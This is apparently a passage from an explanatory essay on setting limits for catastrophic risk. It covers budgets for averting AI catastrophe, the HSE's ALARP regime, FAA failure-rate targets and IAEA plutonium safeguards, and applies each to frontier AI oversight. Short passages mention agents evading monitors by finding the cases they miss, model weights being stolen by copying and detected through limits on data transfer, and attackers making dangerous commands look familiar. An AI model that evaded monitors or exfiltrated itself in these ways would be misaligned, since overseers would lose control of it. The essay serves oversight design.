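Suppose that averting each threat costs 7 per cent of whatever consumption remains. Averting any one of them passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it costs 7 per cent and is worth 10. But averting all 12 would cost 58 per cent of consumption and be worth only 57 per cent, so averting none would be better than averting all of them. The best choice is to avert five. By then, people have given up so much that paying to avert a sixth would hurt them more than it would help.

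If the projects are cheap, this problem almost disappears and an overseer can again judge each one separately. It matters for very expensive measures, such as closing an industry. A budget for preventing catastrophes should therefore be set by comparing all the major threats, including those that another organisation is responsible for.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates such a budget for the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

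If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a typical American figure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or about 6 per cent of current GDP.

This is what removing the risk completely would be worth. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and is zero if spending has no effect. Jones models this effect and finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even without counting future generations.

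The estimate depends on probabilities that nobody can check against experience, and the effectiveness of safety spending is at least as uncertain. It also takes a value based on small risks to individuals and applies it to the death of everyone at once. That probably makes the estimate too low for anyone who cares about humanity's survival as well as their own. Martin and Pindyck's argument is a reason to lower the estimate, since money spent on AI safety isn't available for preventing epidemics or nuclear war.

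### The case against absolute limits

Taken literally, a rule against accepting any risk of catastrophe would let an overseer avoid these uncertain calculations only by forbidding almost everything. A hospital or a crowded market could cause an epidemic, just as a biology laboratory could, and no overseer can prove that the probability is exactly zero.

Banning an activity also does harm. Stopping all 100,000 acts a day would block nearly 33 million more harmless acts a year than the looser standard would. Suppose one in a million of these would have saved a life, perhaps by helping a doctor recognise a rare disease. The ban would then lead to about 33 more deaths a year. It would also remove a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 3.6 per cent, so it would save lives on average only if the catastrophe would kill more than about 900 people. The ban is clearly better if the catastrophe is a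 global epidemic, but it may well be worse if it is an industrial accident.

The alternative to a dangerous activity may have catastrophic risks of its own. Weitzman asks how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of nuclear power and of deliberate attempts to cool the planet. A limit that applied only to new technologies would not cover the danger of keeping old ones.

A small positive limit, such as 0.01 per cent a year, does not require certainty, but it takes no account of an activity's benefits. An activity with a risk of 0.011 per cent would be unacceptable even if it saved thousands of lives, while a nearly useless one with a risk of 0.009 per cent would be acceptable. Dividing a project into ten smaller ones could also bring each within the limit without making anyone safer. The overseer therefore needs to apply the limit to the total risk, then decide which activities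 deserve a share of the permitted risk.

Limits on risk still have a practical advantage when the people who estimate the benefits also profit from the activity. They can justify almost any risk by overstating the benefits, whereas a limit at least confines the argument to the risk. But they can also understate the risk, and the record will usually stay clean even if they do. A limit of 0.01 per cent a year protects people only if the overseer can tell a risk of that size from one of 1 per cent.

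## How are limits set where one failure may be too many?

Setting a limit on the risk of catastrophe can work better than comparing costs when nobody can estimate the worst outcomes. But somebody has to choose the number and check that people keep to it. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear material have done both for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, explains its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for aircraft systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, defines its goals in the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

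| Overseer | Limit or goal | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 1 in 1,000 a year | The chance that a particular worker dies |
| HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year | The chance that a particular member of the public dies |
| HSE | 1 in 5,000 a year | The chance that one major industrial site has an accident that kills 50 or more people |
| FAA | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | The chance of any one kind of catastrophic system failure |
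| IAEA | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Material that could go missing before inspectors notice |

The aviation limit looks about 200,000 times stricter than the limit for an industrial site mostly because the two use different units. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of suffering one of them each year. That is slightly worse than the industrial limit.

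### What British employers must do

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in special cases such as emergency crews saving lives. If the yearly risk of death is below one in a million, it usually asks for no further improvement unless one is reasonably practicable. It tolerates risks between these levels if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", a test known as ALARP.

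HSE published the first version of this framework in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE still relies on the same principles. The limits on individual risk reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. The 50-death limit is based on one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from the industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that this limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

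HSE admits that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, less than a twentieth of the limit. An overseer who enforced only the upper limit would therefore rarely have had to act, and most of the pressure on employers comes from ALARP.

The test dates from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE's guidance to inspectors, an employer can refuse a safety measure because of the money, time and trouble involved only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, not merely greater than the benefit.

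Suppose a guard rail would halve the yearly risk of death for 100 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It would prevent 0.005 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the rail is worth £10,000 a year, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not justify paying more. HSE has no fixed formula for when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but its specialists start from rules of thumb that HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for the public when the risk is low, and 10 for the public when it is high. With a factor of 3, the employer would have to install the rail unless it cost more than £30,000 a year.

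An overseer could build the same disproportion factor into a gate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected loss blocks acts with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. A disproportion factor of 10 lowers that threshold to about 0.1 per cent. The overseer still weighs misses against false alarms, but deliberately gives misses extra weight. HSE thinks this extra weight also partly makes up for errors in the estimates, which do more damage when the risk is high.

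HSE also ignores what a particular firm can afford when it applies ALARP, so an employer cannot reject a measure on the grounds that it is short of money. If several measures are reasonably practicable, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is nearly as safe and much cheaper.

Erring towards safety can become expensive. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, Bassett and colleagues, 2025) lists risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high costs and delays in Britain's nuclear sector, and attributes it to a system that punishes failure. An inspector may lose a career for approving a dangerous reactor but probably won't for delaying a safe one, so the tilt towards safety can grow well beyond what anybody intended.

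Death records are enough to check the individual limits in a large industry. They are almost useless for checking the 50-death limit, because an overseer would need about 15,000 accident-free years at comparable sites to show that the risk was below 1 in 5,000. HSE inspectors therefore usually check whether a site follows recognised good practice, such as fitting guards to machines, without calculating the risk.

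### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's number comes from rough estimates. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to prove that the total was low enough would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, which is one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and keeps the figure because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

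Less serious failures can be more frequent. The allowed rate falls a hundredfold with each step in severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

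Confirming the last figure by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate it from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose a disaster requires a main component to fail while its backup is already broken. Suppose also that the main component fails once in a million hours, a rate the fleet could test in a single year, and that the backup is broken without anybody knowing for one thousandth of the time. Both are then out of action about once in a billion hours.

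This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. If one in 100 of the main component's failures comes from something that also destroys the backup, such as a fire, the true rate is about 11 in a billion. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes. It also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Meeting the numerical target isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

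The FAA includes warning systems in the calculation. If a failure is catastrophic only when the crew receives no warning, the combination of the failure and a missing warning must be rarer than the limit. A warning system for a reliable component can therefore miss a larger share of failures than one for an unreliable component. The manufacturer must also limit false warnings.

Aviation safety has no reliable probabilities for crew mistakes or for design errors in complex systems. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate how often crews make mistakes, so manufacturers have specialists judge whether pilots would recognise a warning and have time to act. If so, the analysis assumes that they will act correctly. Complex systems have too many possible states to test them all for design errors, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead, with requirements and checks that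 become stricter as the possible consequences get worse. The figure of one in a billion therefore doesn't include the chance of a design error, such as one caused by a programmer's misunderstanding.

### Counting plutonium

The IAEA bases its goals on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly someone could make one. The goals don't depend on how likely a government is to build a secret bomb, which the IAEA can't estimate.

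A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that the IAEA can't rule out being enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The other important figure is the conversion time, how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the necessary factories already exist and that the bomb's other parts are ready.

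| Stolen material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors check. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium metal once a year, they might discover a theft long after the thief had made bomb parts. Yearly visits are less risky for low-enriched uranium, but still too infrequent in the worst case.

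The remaining choice is the detection probability, the chance that inspectors notice if a significant quantity is missing. The IAEA sets targets for this in its internal plan for each state, and the glossary gives 50 per cent as an example target for one type of fuel inspection. Suppose a store holds 100 containers of 1 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty eight. An inspector who opens eight containers at random has about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one empty, and one who opens 25 has about a 91 per cent chance.

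These figures assume that the thief takes everything from each container. Taking 80 grams from each of the 100 containers would also yield 8 kg, and the inspector would need to weigh the contents accurately to detect this. Measurement becomes the main difficulty at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a typical measurement error of 0.1 per cent, the error is 8 kg, which is as large as the quantity the inspectors are trying to detect.

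The size of the significant quantity is open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. In the store example, the inspector would have to open 16 containers instead of eight to keep a 50 per cent chance of detection.

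Cost affects even a limit that looks purely technical. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says that the IAEA can't afford to meet its timeliness goals everywhere, and that many of the facilities those goals cover pose very little risk. The agency now adapts its inspections to each state, and it can check some facilities less once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

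An inspector can verify these goals better than a limit on a tiny probability, because plutonium can be counted and weighed. But an inspector can detect a shortage only in material that a state has declared. The IAEA changed its methods in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states whose agreements covered all their nuclear material. It now also analyses every plausible route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon.

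### Limits for frontier AI

AI companies have mostly set limits on what a model can do, rather than on the probability of a disaster. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets capability thresholds rather than a maximum probability for such harm. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

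Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this by dividing each risk into tiers, defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies can add estimates of the risk itself, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Within these rules, each company sets the level of the limit that is meant to restrain it.

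Outsiders can, in principle, test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they can't tell from the result how much risk remains after the company adds safeguards, or whether two companies with different thresholds accept the same risk. A numerical limit on risk would make both questions easier to ask. Somebody would also have to say how much risk the public should bear, a decision that Britain's ministers at least made openly for Canvey Island.

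The case against a numerical limit is that the estimates may be too poor to support it. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. The model makes 900 more people capable of such an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying one out in a given year. Without safeguards, the added risk is about 0.9 per cent, so the safeguards have to stop about 99 per cent of these people to meet the limit. But nobody knows the 1 in 100,000 figure well, and the share they have to stop would be 89 per cent if that figure is ten times too high and 99.9 per cent if it is ten times too low.

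A company that wanted to release the model could easily pick the convenient estimate. It therefore seems unwise to let a single number decide whether a release goes ahead, but that isn't a reason to avoid making estimates. A capability threshold also depends on beliefs about who might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and those beliefs are harder to challenge if the company never writes them down. A regulator could start from a rough limit on risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it under several sets of assumptions, and then enforce the capability thresholds.

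### Can AI borrow the older limits?

HSE's limits differ greatly when applied to a catastrophe that could kill everyone. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one, each person's annual risk of death from it would be 1 in 10,000, which is right at HSE's limit for the public. The 50-death limit is much stricter. If we extended it far beyond its intended use, by lowering the allowed probability in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year. The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million, so a company could justify vastly different levels of risk depending on which one it used.

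The aviation figure depends on knowing how often parts fail and whether they fail together, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change with the wording of an instruction, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. An agent trying to evade its monitors would also look for the cases they miss. An AI developer who claimed a risk of one in a billion per action would therefore lack the kind of evidence an aircraft manufacturer has.

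Overseers of AI agents could more easily borrow the rules that aviation uses where it lacks good probabilities. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its numerical limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An overseer could require that no single error by an agent, a classifier or a person can delete both a database and its backups. Inspectors can check whether a system meets that rule without knowing how often agents, classifiers or people make errors.

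Aviation's treatment of human error is less suitable. It assumes that people respond correctly to a clear warning, which may be reasonable for trained pilots who rarely see one but would be a poor assumption for users who approve hundreds of requests. In Anthropic's experiment, even professional testers let through most of the dangerous commands.

Nuclear safeguards work partly because an inventory can show that plutonium is missing. An inventory would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because the thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. But the overseer can limit how fast a copy can be sent out. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and its computers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, sending a complete copy takes at least 100 days. A weekly check that reliably detected the traffic would find the theft when at most 7 per cent of the model had been sent. As with conversion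 times, the overseer sets the interval between checks by how soon the harm becomes irreversible.

ALARP may be the easiest of the older rules to apply, because it involves deciding whether one more safeguard is worth adding, which people can often do without knowing the total risk. They still need some idea of how much each safeguard helps. HSE usually relies on good practice built up over decades of accidents, and it warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough. AI companies have had far less time to learn which safeguards work, so following one another's practices would be weaker evidence of safety.

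### An agent that asks before it acts

Another approach builds the limit into how an agent learns. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so they let it try everything. This is unacceptable when a mistake could be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor before acting.

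At each step the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Let μ₁ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at the first step, μ₂ the chance at the second, and so on up to the last step, T. The chance of getting through all of them is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Multiplying the results of the steps means that a good result at one step can't make up for a catastrophe at another. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

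If the mentor's choices can vary without restriction from one situation to the next, any agent must either keep asking about a fixed share of situations forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent then can't use advice about one situation to judge the next, so it risks a catastrophe every time it acts without asking.

Better results are possible when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning method could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the regret and the share of steps that need help approach zero as the number of steps grows. The agent asks for help when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already recommended the action it plans to take, and otherwise acts alone.

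The mentor's workload can grow even as the agent asks about a smaller share of its steps. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 20,000 in its first million. The share has fallen from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but the mentor has answered 20 times as many questions. The result also concerns very long runs, so an overseer can't use it to predict how many questions the agent will ask in the first week.

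The guarantee depends on the mentor too, because regret compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor takes a small risk at every step, those risks build up, and an agent with no regret would be just as likely as the mentor to cause a catastrophe. A mentor who gets tired and approves almost everything would increase the risk further.

The agent must also be able to tell when two situations are similar enough that an action that is safe in one is about as safe in the other. This is hard for AI agents on computers, where the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. An attacker can also make a dangerous situation resemble a familiar one. An agent that compared only the text of commands would see nothing new in either case, so it wouldn't ask.

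Asking for help therefore can't replace a limit on what the agent is able to do. It works best when mistakes can be repaired in most situations, the dangerous situations look different from the rest, and the mentor has time to think about each question.
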